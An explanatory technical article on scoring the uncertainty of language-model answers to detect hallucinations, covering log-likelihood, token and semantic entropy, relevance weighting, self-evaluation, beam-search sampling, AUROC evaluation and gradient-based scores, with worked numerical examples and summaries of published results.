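# Token probabilities, entropies and gradients as signs of error in language model answers

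## What an uncertainty score is and how it is tested

A large language model writes wrong answers about as fluently as right ones, so readers find it hard to tell them apart by the wording. An uncertainty score is a number computed for each answer and meant to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. A program can withhold answers that score above a threshold or pass them to a person. Researchers call this field uncertainty quantification, and *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) surveys it as a way to catch hallucinations, meaning output that is false or unsupported by the supplied context.

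Many of these scores start from the probabilities the model gave to the words it wrote, or from the entropy (roughly, the spread) of what it might have written instead. A newer group starts from gradients, which measure how sharply the answer's probability would change in response to small changes in the numbers inside the model. Gradients take extra computation, and researchers disagree about whether they are useful enough to justify it. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, found that their gradient score did little better than guessing on a collection of trivia questions. On the same collection, *Gradients with Respect to Semantics Preserving Embeddings Tell the Uncertainty* (2026) reports that a gradient score ranked first of fourteen methods for all three models tested. Understanding how both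 results are possible requires knowing what the scores measure and how researchers grade them.

### From question to answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the network keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that every layer revises in turn. In Llama 3.1 8B, a model whose weights Meta has released, the list has 4,096 entries. After the last layer the model multiplies the hidden state at the latest position by a matrix, and the result is one raw score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

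$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the vocabulary held only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Something must then pick a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so a repeated question gets the same answer. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, and ten runs may give ten different answers. Either way the program appends the token to the text and runs the network again, which is why the literature describes generation as autoregressive. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, write the probability of a whole answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a question $x$ as the product of the steps:

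$$P_\theta(y \mid x) = P_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \cdot P_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots P_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers learned during training. Each factor is the probability of one token, given the question and the answer's earlier tokens.

Products of many numbers below one become tiny, so it is easier to add logarithms. The log-likelihood of an answer is the sum of the logarithms of its token probabilities. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5 has probability 0.4 and log-likelihood −0.92 (with natural logarithms, as throughout). The negative log-likelihood, here 0.92, is about the simplest uncertainty score there is. Extra tokens can only raise it, so many scores divide it by the length of the answer.

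Token entropy describes the whole set of probabilities at one position, including those of the tokens that the model did not choose:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

The entropy for the three-token vocabulary above is 0.83. It would be 0.11 if the probabilities were 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and 1.10, the maximum for three tokens, if they were equal.

The same formula works for whole answers if the sum runs over every answer the model could give. There are too many to list, so in practice one estimates the entropy from perhaps ten sampled answers. Semantic entropy, introduced in *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023), first groups the samples by meaning. An entropy over answers is a score for the question, whichever answer the model ends up giving, whereas a log-likelihood is a score for one particular answer. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) reserves "uncertainty"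 for the first kind of score and "confidence" for the second, and found that confidence was the more reliable guide to whether a given response was correct. Most later papers use "uncertainty" for both.

### Gradients, and the access each score needs

A forward pass is a run of the network from the question to the probabilities. For the question "In which country did the Battle of El Alamein take place?", it might end with a probability of 0.9 on "Egypt". A gradient measures how much that 0.9, or its logarithm, would change if one of the numbers inside the model were slightly different.

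Suppose a toy model has a single weight $w$ and gives the answer probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-w})$. The derivative of $\log p$ with respect to $w$ is $1-p$. At $w=0$ the probability and the derivative are both 0.5, so raising $w$ by 0.1 raises the log-likelihood by about 0.05. At $w=3$ the probability is 0.95, and the same increase in $w$ adds only about 0.005. The log-likelihood is less sensitive to the weight when the model is more confident, which is the intuition behind gradient-based scores. In this model the derivative adds no information beyond the probability, but in a real network with billions of weights, the gradient could.

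A parameter gradient is a list with one entry per weight. One backward pass computes the whole list, starting from the answer's log-likelihood and applying the chain rule layer by layer from the output to the input. Training uses the same procedure and then changes the weights, while scoring does not change them. A score has to be a single number, so the list is reduced to its Euclidean length, its squared length or the average absolute value of its entries. For example, a gradient of (0.3, −0.4) has length 0.5. One can also differentiate with respect to hidden states instead of weights. A semantic gradient does this for the hidden states that encode what the question means.

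The scores that can be computed depend on how much access a model allows. Many commercial models return only text, and for these Lin and colleagues sample several responses and measure how far they agree. Log-likelihood and token entropy require token probabilities, which only some interfaces provide. Gradients require the weights themselves. Both 2026 papers therefore used open-weight models, ranging from 1 billion weights (OLMo 1B) to 14 billion (Phi-4), so their findings may or may not carry over to the much larger systems that most people use.

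A gradient score requires access to the model's weights but avoids repeated sampling. Grünefeld and colleagues report that their score needs one backward pass per answer, while the entropy methods need ten extra generated answers, and that it ran 46 to 107 times faster than the alternatives. *Gradients with Respect to Semantics Preserving Embeddings Tell the Uncertainty* reports a much smaller gap. On Llama 3.1 8B, its semantic gradient added 0.20 to 0.26 seconds per question, and semantic entropy added 0.38 to 0.58. Most of the difference between the two papers comes from sampling time, since semantic entropy took 5 to 11 seconds per question in Grünefeld and colleagues' tests. The time saved probably depends a good deal on how efficiently the answers are sampled.

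### Two kinds of uncertainty

Lin and colleagues give an example of a question with more than one valid answer. In 2023, a person asked "when did the Philadelphia Eagles win their latest Super Bowl" could fairly reply 2017 or 2018, because the game took place in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season. If a model splits its probability between the two years, its uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that more training data would not remove it.

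A question might ask in which genre the American Callan Pinckney's system became a best-selling series of books and videos. The answer is fitness. A small model whose training data rarely or never included the name might split its probability between fitness and cookery, and here more data would help. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge. Kang and colleagues link it closely to hallucination, arguing that a model is more likely to make something up when it must answer without the relevant knowledge.

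In both cases the model's output may look the same, half the probability on one answer and half on another. The standard way to separate them, which comes from Bayesian statistics, is to imagine many versions of the model, each with weights that fit the training data about as well as the others. The total entropy of their averaged prediction then splits in two:

$$\underbrace{H[y \mid x]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[y \mid x, \theta]\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I[y; \theta \mid x]}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

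The first term on the right is the average entropy within each version. The second, the mutual information between answer and weights, measures how much the versions' predictions differ. Suppose there are two versions. On the Eagles question, each assigns probability 0.5 to 2017 and 0.5 to 2018, so the total entropy is 0.69, all of it within the versions and therefore aleatoric. On the Pinckney question, one version assigns probability 1 to fitness and the other assigns probability 1 to cookery. Their average is again an even split with entropy 0.69, but each version's own entropy is zero, so all of it is epistemic.

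Anyone who uses a language model has only one set of weights, and training a second is usually too expensive. The formula therefore defines the distinction but gives no practical way to measure it. Gradients are appealing because they might stand in for the other trained versions of the model.

Liang and colleagues stress that the boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on how the problem is set up. If the Eagles question specifies "in which season", 2017 is the only correct answer. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) instead distinguishes ambiguity in the prompt, gaps in the model's knowledge and randomness in decoding, and warns that these overlap and do not add up to a single total. The older distinction is still useful for error detection because it identifies a specific way a score can fail. A score that rises with aleatoric uncertainty will flag "2018",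 even though it is an acceptable answer to the original question. Some errors also involve neither kind of uncertainty. Grünefeld and colleagues point out that a model may have memorised a distorted fact and give it with high confidence, in which case an uncertainty score will not detect the error.

### Grading a score with AUROC

To test a score, researchers ask a model a set of questions, mark each answer right or wrong, and check whether the wrong answers scored higher. They usually summarize the result with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Random scores give an AUROC of about 0.5, scores that rank every wrong answer above every right one give 1, and a value below 0.5 means that right answers tend to get the higher uncertainty scores.

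Suppose three wrong answers have uncertainty scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and three right answers have scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. There are nine ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one. The wrong answers at 0.9 and 0.6 each score higher than all three right answers, which gives six pairs in the correct order. The wrong answer at 0.3 scores higher than the right answers at 0.2 and 0.1 but lower than the one at 0.5, which gives two more. Eight of the nine pairs are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 0.89.

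AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring all six or dividing them by a thousand leaves it at 0.89. It therefore measures ranking and not calibration. Scores are calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the answers with a stated 30% chance of error are wrong. Measuring only ranking suits gradient scores, since a squared gradient length has no natural unit and cannot be read as a probability. But a high AUROC does not provide a threshold for rejecting answers; one has to find that using answers whose correctness is already known. Lin and colleagues argue for putting ranking first, because a score has to order answers usefully before overconfidence becomes the problem to solve, and calibration can follow.

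The two answers in a pair usually come from different questions, because in these tests each model gives one graded answer per question. For example, a wrong answer about Callan Pinckney is compared with a right answer about the Eagles. If open-ended questions raise the uncertainty scores of their correct answers, the AUROC falls, even if the score separates wrong answers from right ones well within a single type of question.

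Grünefeld and colleagues add a step by fitting a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to predict correctness from the score. They then compute the AUROC from its predictions. With one score as input, the regression can only keep or reverse the order in which the score ranks the answers. When they combine two scores, it also learns from marked answers how much weight to give each.

### The questions and the judge

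Three collections of questions recur in this literature. The largest is *TriviaQA*, for which Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) gathered 95,956 questions with answers, including the El Alamein question, from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. They built it to test reading comprehension and supplied documents that contain the answers, but research on uncertainty mostly uses it to test what the model remembers. Nearly all the answers are short names or things. In a sample of 200, 93% were titles of Wikipedia articles.

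Welbl, Liu and Gardner (2017), in *Crowdsourcing Multiple Choice Science Questions*, paid crowd workers to write SciQ, a set of about 13,700 multiple-choice science exam questions. One asks what type of organism people commonly use to make foods such as cheese and yogurt, and the reference answer is "mesophilic organisms". *Gradients with Respect to Semantics Preserving Embeddings Tell the Uncertainty* uses 1,000 of the questions for free-form question answering. It groups SciQ with TriviaQA as datasets in which all correct answers to a question mean the same thing.

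TruthfulQA is a different sort of test, with 817 questions in 38 categories, many of them written to draw out popular misconceptions. Both 2026 papers use the example "What happens to you if you eat watermelon seeds?" The folk answer, that they grow in your stomach, is false, while "nothing happens" and "they pass through your digestive system" both count as true. The question mixes the two kinds of uncertainty because a model may assign probability to both the myth and the fact, and even a model that strongly favors the fact can phrase it in several acceptable ways.

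Researchers usually have thousands of free-form answers to mark, so they use software. Grünefeld and colleagues had a language model check whether each answer meant the same as one of the reference answers. *Gradients with Respect to Semantics Preserving Embeddings Tell the Uncertainty* mainly used BEM, an automatic measure of whether two answers to a question are equivalent. It also used a language model to re-mark the answers from Llama 3.1 8B, and the ranking of methods was much the same. A "wrong answer" in an AUROC is therefore one that a program marked wrong, and whether "bacteria" is marked wrong as an answer to the cheese question depends on how strict the program is.

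## The case for probabilities and entropies

Information-based scores use only a model's output probabilities, and the case for them is that training should already have made those probabilities a good guide to which answers are wrong. Developers first train a language model to predict text. The training penalty at each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so probabilities that do not match real frequencies raise the average penalty. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to one of two possible answers in cases where that answer is right only 60% of the time. Its average penalty is 0.696, and giving 0.6 instead would lower it to 0.673, so training favors the change.

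The argument is easiest to accept when the whole answer is one token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, including TruthfulQA, provided the prompt listed the options with letters.

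Open-ended answers are harder, because a model divides its probability among many wordings of the same answer. To correct overconfidence in "Paris", it would have to lower the probability of every wording that means Paris, starting with the first token. It can do this only if its internal state, before it writes anything, already encodes how likely it is to answer Paris. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, prove that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no correction of this kind would lower its penalty. They conjecture that training finds the corrections that are easy to learn. They tested models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets. Base models, which have had only the initial training on text, were reliably calibrated over meanings when they answered in a word or a sentence. They were not when they reasoned step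 by step before answering, and neither were instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests.

Calibration alone does not make a good error detector. A model that gave every answer a probability of 0.7 and was right 70% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC would be 0.5. If a calibrated model's probabilities vary from question to question, its less probable answers are wrong more often, so a score based on them will tend to rank errors above correct answers.

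### Scores from a single answer

The cheapest scores need only the answer the model has already given. They differ mainly in how they treat length. Compare an answer of one token, to which the model gave 0.5, with an answer of four tokens, to which it gave 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9:

| Score | One-token answer | Four-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.69 | 1.01 |
| Negative log-likelihood divided by length | 0.69 | 0.25 |
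| Perplexity | 2.00 | 1.29 |
| Negative logarithm of the least likely token's probability | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the length-normalised negative log-likelihood, so the two always rank answers in the same order. Total negative log-likelihood can rate the longer of two answers as more uncertain even when perplexity rates it as less uncertain. Scoring each answer by its least likely token gives a tie if those tokens are equally probable. This score makes sense if one doubtful word, perhaps a name or a date, decides whether the answer is right.

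Mean token entropy is the token entropy averaged over the positions of the answer. If the chosen token has probability 0.5 and a single alternative has the other 0.5, the entropy at that position is 0.69. If fifty alternatives have probability 0.01 each, the entropy is 2.65, although the log-likelihood of the chosen token is the same.

Whether to divide an answer's log-probability by its length depends on the questions. *Semantic Uncertainty* points out that dividing amounts to assuming that long answers are no more uncertain on average than short ones. That can be false on TriviaQA, where the reference answers are so short that a long reply may be a sign of error. In the paper's tests, dividing made no difference on TriviaQA but a large difference on CoQA, where the questions are about supplied passages and the answers vary more in length.

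Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, compared these scores on six question-answering datasets, using base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 8B. They evaluated each score by its prediction–rejection ratio, which measures how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves as the most uncertain ones are withheld first. The ratio is 0 if the withholding order is no better than random and 1 if it is the best possible. Compared with negative log-likelihood, perplexity did better on two of the six models and worse on four. Mean token entropy did better on all six, but by only 0.005 to 0.031, and most of these gaps are within the margins of error.

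### Why one greedy answer might be enough

Researchers have mostly either ignored the negative log-likelihood of a single answer or used it as a baseline for more elaborate methods. Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, argue that it has as good a theoretical basis as entropy. They start from scoring rules, which penalise a forecast once the outcome is known. A rule is proper if stating the true probabilities gives the lowest expected penalty. One can then measure a model's uncertainty as the expected penalty if outcomes followed the model's own probabilities.

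The choice of rule determines the measure. The logarithmic rule sets the penalty at $-\log p(y)$ for the outcome $y$, and its expected value is the entropy. The zero-one rule considers only the most likely answer, $y^*$, and the expected penalty is the chance that some other answer occurs:

$$1 - p(y^* \mid x)$$

Ranking questions by this quantity gives the same order as ranking them by $-\log p(y^* \mid x)$, the negative log-likelihood of the most likely answer. Both rules produce a second term, which measures how far other plausible settings of the weights would disagree with the current one. Aichberger and colleagues leave it out, as entropy methods do, because it is very hard to estimate. They call the remaining term aleatoric and the omitted one epistemic. But the aleatoric term can also rise when a model has little knowledge of a subject, because the model may then spread its probability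 over many answers.

Finding $y^*$ exactly would mean searching every possible string, so they use the greedy answer in its place and call the resulting score G-NLL:

$$\text{G-NLL} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \max_{y_t} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Greedy decoding can miss the most likely answer. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, two continuations each have probability 0.5, and after B, one continuation has probability 0.9. The greedy answer begins with A and has probability 0.30, while the most likely answer begins with B and has probability 0.36. Beam search would find that answer because it extends several partial answers at once and keeps the most probable. On TriviaQA, Aichberger and colleagues found that beam search improved error detection slightly over greedy decoding, and that scoring one randomly sampled answer was clearly worse than either.

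They also argue that entropy is harder to estimate. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.6, "It is Paris" with 0.3 and "Lyon" with 0.1. Five random samples will include "Paris" 99% of the time, which is enough to find the highest probability. But entropy is an average over everything the model might say, including rare answers with very large negative log-likelihoods. If log-likelihoods span a range of 20, the paper's bound requires about 3,000 samples to guarantee, with 95% confidence, an estimate within 0.5 of the true entropy. Far fewer are usually enough in practice, but the ten or so that researchers draw can leave a lot of noise in the estimate.

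The experiments used base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, and of Falcon Mamba 7B, which has a different architecture. The questions came from TriviaQA, SVAMP (elementary mathematics problems) and NQ-Open (questions people had typed into Google). G-NLL averaged an AUROC of 0.721, and the best entropy method, which used ten sampled answers per question, averaged 0.707. G-NLL came first in 13 of 18 combinations of model, answer length and marking method. Of the other five, three used the instruction-tuned 70B Llama and two used sentence-length answers from Falcon Mamba.

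A lead of 0.014 is small, but G-NLL needs no sampling, so it would be attractive even if it only tied. The way answers are marked can change the AUROC by much more than this. For short answers from the base 8B Llama, the AUROC of G-NLL was 0.824 when a program marked them by word overlap with the reference and 0.726 when a language model marked them.

### Entropy over meanings

In the Paris example G-NLL is $-\log 0.6$, or 0.51, although the model gives 0.9 of its probability to answers that mean Paris. Aichberger and colleagues acknowledge that G-NLL takes no account of meaning. Plain entropy has the same problem. Predictive entropy, the entropy over complete answers, is here

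$$-(0.6\log 0.6 + 0.3\log 0.3 + 0.1\log 0.1) = 0.90$$

For a real model, researchers draw $N$ samples and average their negative log-likelihoods:

$$H \approx -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(y^{(n)} \mid x)$$

Ten samples have a 35% chance of containing no "Lyon". If seven were "Paris" and three were "It is Paris", the estimate would be 0.72.

More samples would reduce that error but would leave the uncertainty about wording in the total. Semantic entropy removes it. The method first samples several answers to the question, usually about ten. It then groups those with the same meaning, using a smaller language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Two answers belong together if each follows from the other. The program attaches the question to both before checking, because "Paris" on its own makes no claim. Next it adds up the probabilities in each group, which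 gives 0.9 for Paris and 0.1 for Lyon. Last, it takes the entropy of the totals:

$$-(0.9\log 0.9 + 0.1\log 0.1) = 0.33$$

The difference of 0.57 is exactly the uncertainty about wording. The model answers Paris 90% of the time, and when it does, it chooses between two phrasings with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, which have an entropy of 0.64.

The meanings in a set of samples help detect errors even without the model's token probabilities. With a 30-billion-parameter base model on TriviaQA, *Semantic Uncertainty* found an average of 1.9 distinct meanings in ten samples when the model's answer was right and 3.9 when it was wrong. Counting the meanings gave an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.83 for semantic entropy. A discrete version of semantic entropy, which works with models that return only text, estimates each meaning's probability from its share of the samples. If nine of ten answers mean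 Paris, the entropy is again 0.33.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, with answers about a sentence long, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790, while length-normalised entropy over strings averaged 0.691. A classifier they trained to predict errors from the model's final hidden state averaged 0.687. That result supports the view that the output distribution holds most of the usable signal, although a classifier's performance also depends on the examples used to train it.

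These figures are hard to reconcile with those of Aichberger and colleagues, who found that semantic entropy scored only about 0.55 to 0.63 on sentence-length answers. Both groups used TriviaQA, SVAMP and NQ-Open, but Farquhar and colleagues tested older models and two more datasets. Their main comparisons did not include the likelihood of the greedy answer, so their results do not show whether semantic entropy would have beaten it.

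Grouping can also go wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes gave the year, 1998, and sometimes the full date, 1 October 1998. The program put these in separate groups, so semantic entropy wrongly flagged the answer. *Semantic Uncertainty* reports a hand check of 300 samples, in which the grouping model was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA.

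Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, object to sorting answers into all-or-nothing groups, because "apple" then counts as no closer to "granny smith" than to "house". They instead put the similarity of every pair of answers in a matrix, scale the matrix so that its diagonal sums to 1, and take the entropy of its eigenvalues. For two equally frequent answers with similarity $s$, the eigenvalues are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$. The score is 0.69 if the answers are unrelated, as in semantic entropy, and 0 if they are identical. With a similarity of 0.8, perhaps reasonable for "1998" and "1 October 1998", it is 0.33. Nikitin and colleagues report that this score improved on semantic entropy across several tasks and models. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, compared 24 methods that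 need only a model's text and found that none was best in every setting.

### Weighting by relevance

Another way to discount wording is to give less weight to words that carry little meaning. *Shifting Attention to Relevance* (Duan, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that is asked what dividing an object's mass by its volume gives, and answers "density of an object". Only "density" really matters, but the model may assign its lowest probability to "of", because the answer could have continued in many other ways. If the four words have probabilities 0.9, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9, the negative log-likelihood is 1.64, and "of" contributes 1.20 of it.

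Their method, SAR, deletes each token in turn and uses a separate model to measure how much the meaning changes. SAR then scales these changes to sum to 1 and uses them as weights on the tokens' negative log-probabilities. If the four words had weights of 0.7, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.2, the score would be 0.17, compared with 0.41 if they were weighted equally.

SAR does something similar for whole answers. It draws several samples and raises the probability of each one according to its similarity to the others:

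$$E(s_j) = -\log\Big(p(s_j \mid x) + \frac{1}{t}\sum_{k\neq j} g(s_j, s_k)\,p(s_k \mid x)\Big)$$

Here $g$ is the similarity, from 0 to 1, and $t$ sets how much agreement counts. In the France example, if the two answers that mean Paris have similarity 1, all other pairs have similarity 0, and $t=1$, then the score for "Paris" is $-\log(0.6+0.3)$. The sum inside the logarithm is the probability of the meaning, which semantic entropy also recovers. Herbold and Lemmerich (2026) generalize this connection in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, treating grouping by meaning and weighting by similarity as hard and soft versions of the same operation on the model's probabilities. Duan and colleagues set $t$ to 0.001 in their experiments, which makes agreement count a thousand times as much as it does at $t=1$.

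On TriviaQA and SciQ, with four instruction-tuned models of 13 to 33 billion parameters, most of the benefit came from comparing whole answers. Predictive entropy had an average AUROC of 0.675. Weighting the tokens raised it only to 0.678, while weighting the answers raised it to 0.727 and doing both raised it to 0.724. Semantic entropy did worse than predictive entropy, at 0.653. Combining the two kinds of weighting helped more on CoQA with a 30-billion-parameter base model, where each alone had an AUROC of 0.723 and the two together had 0.748.

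SAR's advantage has not carried over reliably to other tests. In the comparison by Fadeeva and colleagues, it beat plain negative log-likelihood on only two of the six models, the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B, and its margin on Qwen was tiny.

### Asking the model about its answer

Another way to use output probabilities is to ask the model a second question. Kadavath and colleagues show the model the original question and a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false, and take the probability of "(A)" as the score, which they call P(True). Because the second reply is a single token, this method avoids the problem that the same answer can be worded in many ways.

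A model tends to rate its own answers as plausible, which makes self-evaluation difficult. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. Adding twenty examples improved calibration more than it improved the ranking of right and wrong answers. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, especially for short answers. With both aids, the answers that the 52-billion-parameter model rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general.

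P(True) has done much worse with smaller models. In Fadeeva and colleagues' tests on models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, its prediction–rejection ratios were between −0.11 and 0.11, about what a random order would give. Farquhar and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.698 with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, and they suggest it might become more competitive in very capable models. Most published comparisons use small models, so they may underestimate P(True) for the systems people now use.

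### The cost of sampling

G-NLL needs no sampled answers. Methods that compare answers can use fewer samples, since the first few often provide most of the benefit. Duan and colleagues found that generating five samples took 5.3 seconds per question and that grouping them for semantic entropy raised the total to 6.8. Their answer-weighting score needed only two samples and 2.6 seconds, and had a higher AUROC on both TriviaQA and SciQ.

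Many random samples are also redundant. With Gemma 3 4B on TriviaQA, Fadeeva and colleagues found that when answers were two to four tokens long, about 30% to 50% of the samples repeated an earlier one. They propose replacing random samples with the candidates from beam search, which are all different. Because beam search selects probable answers and does not draw them at random, each candidate $b_i$ needs a weight proportional to its probability. The simplest of their scores is the average dissimilarity between the candidates and the answer $y^*$ that the model gave:

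$$U(y^*) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i\,\big(1 - s(b_i, y^*)\big), \qquad w_i = \frac{p(b_i \mid x)}{\sum_j p(b_j \mid x)}$$

If the model's answer is "Paris" and similarity is again 1 for the same meaning and 0 otherwise, the true average dissimilarity is 0.1, the probability of "Lyon". A beam of two candidates contains "Paris" and "It is Paris", so its estimate is 0, an error of 0.1. Two random samples give an estimate of 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on how many of them are "Lyon". This estimate is right on average, but its typical (root-mean-square) error is 0.21. Leaving out unlikely answers makes the beam slightly inaccurate, but its estimate has no random variation.

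The paper derives a condition for when this exchange reduces the error. The typical error of $M$ random samples is $\sigma/\sqrt{M}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the dissimilarity over everything the model might answer. The beam's error is the probability it leaves out, multiplied by the difference in average dissimilarity between the answers inside it and those outside. The beam does better when its error is below $\sigma/\sqrt{M}$. The paper also gives a simpler threshold, setting $\sigma$ and the difference to their largest possible values, 1/2 and 1. The beam should then do better when its candidates cover more than $1 - 1/(2\sqrt{M})$ of the probability, or 84% for ten candidates. Only 23% of the TriviaQA questions reached this threshold. The paper presents it as sufficient, but it is only a rough guide, because $\sigma$ may be well below 1/2. For example, if ten candidates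 cover 85% of the probability and all agree with the model's answer, while everything outside the beam disagrees with it, the beam's error is 0.15 and that of ten random samples is about 0.11. The beam can also do better with lower coverage if the answers inside and outside it differ little in dissimilarity.

In the experiments, beam candidates did at least as well as random samples for all five scores on all six models. On the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, they raised the prediction–rejection ratio of the dissimilarity score from 0.505 to 0.543, compared with 0.410 for the plain negative log-likelihood. Three to five candidates gave most of the benefit. The gain shrank as answers grew longer and was negligible from about seven tokens on, where random samples contain fewer duplicates. The answers in all six datasets are short.

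These results complicate the argument that one answer is enough. Dissimilarity with beam search did better than the negative log-likelihood on five of the six models and worse on the instruction-tuned Gemma. The product of the two scores did better than the negative log-likelihood on all six. Comparing several answers therefore seems to add information that the probability of one answer lacks, at least in these models. Part of the gain may come from the separate model that judges whether answers agree.

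Sampling also requires choosing a temperature. Dividing the logits by a temperature below 1 before the softmax makes the most likely token even more likely. For example, at a temperature of 0.5, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the next token become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. *Semantic Uncertainty* found that 0.5 worked best, because higher temperatures made answers more varied but less accurate. Herbold and Lemmerich point out that changing the temperature effectively means measuring a different language model, and that researchers know little about how sampling choices affect the resulting scores.

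### Models that are confident and wrong

The most serious objection is that a model can assign nearly all its probability to a false answer. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found such hallucinations even on questions the model could otherwise answer correctly. Some recurred across settings, which suggests that they were systematic rather than chance results of sampling. In *HACK* (2025), 9% to 43% of the hallucinations on questions of this kind came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. Many correct answers came with low certainty.

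Farquhar and colleagues concede the point and limit their claim. Semantic entropy is meant to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily between runs. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes correctly named the protein variant KRAS G12C and sometimes wrongly named KRAS G12D. A misconception learned from the training data would produce the same wrong answer every time, so the entropy would be low. They argue that confabulations must still be common, because semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.790 with every kind of error counted. The classifier trained on hidden states did worse, even though it could in principle have caught consistent errors as well.

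The reply is reasonable, but a score can have an AUROC of that size even if it cannot detect a large group of errors. AUROC is an average over the wrong answers. If a score ranked 70% of them above right answers nine times out of ten, and the other 30% no better than chance, its overall AUROC would be $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.78$.

Instruction tuning could make confident errors more common. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found that the tuning made several open models overconfident on multiple-choice questions. The paper recommends label smoothing, in which the training target leaves a little probability for tokens other than the one in the text. In its tests, this reduced the miscalibration with almost no loss of accuracy. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes rewarding a model during training for correct answers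 and for samples that agree with each other as often as they are correct.

Miscalibration may also be correctable without retraining. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained with human feedback looked badly miscalibrated, but that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. On a true-or-false question, that change turns a probability of 0.95 into 0.76 and one of 0.99 into 0.86. The answers keep the same ranking, so the AUROC does not change. If instruction tuning only exaggerated a model's confidence in this uniform way, it would harm calibration but not error detection.

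The evidence on whether instruction tuning weakens these signals is mixed. In Aichberger and colleagues' tests on short answers from Llama 3.1 8B, with a language model marking the answers, G-NLL had an AUROC of 0.726 for the base model and 0.722 for the instruction-tuned one. Fadeeva and colleagues found that the prediction–rejection ratio of the negative log-likelihood fell between the base and instruction-tuned versions, from 0.410 to 0.344 in Llama, from 0.471 to 0.292 in Gemma and from 0.376 to 0.289 in Qwen. The two versions of a model also get different questions wrong, so some of the decline could come from a change in the errors to be detected.

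## The case for gradients with respect to the model's weights

A score built from output probabilities cannot detect an error if the model gives the wrong answer nearly all its probability. The case for gradients is that such a model may still differ from one that has learned the answer, because slightly different weights would have changed its response. In the Callan Pinckney example, one version of the model assigned cookery a probability of 1, so its entropy was zero. The sign of missing knowledge is the disagreement between the versions, which cannot be detected from the output of just one of them.

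Two answers can have the same probability but differ greatly in how sensitive that probability is to the model's weights. Take a toy model with weights $w_1 = 2.2$ and $w_2 = 0$. For a question with features $x_1$ and $x_2$, its answer has probability $1/(1+e^{-(w_1x_1+w_2x_2)})$. Question A has features (1, 0) and question B has features (1, 3), so both answers have probability 0.90. Suppose each weight is still uncertain by about 0.5 after training. Changing $w_2$ by that amount leaves A's probability unchanged but moves B's to 0.67 or 0.98. The squared length of the probability's gradient is 0.008 for A and 0.08 for B. A gradient-based score therefore distinguishes two answers to which every information-based score gives the same value.

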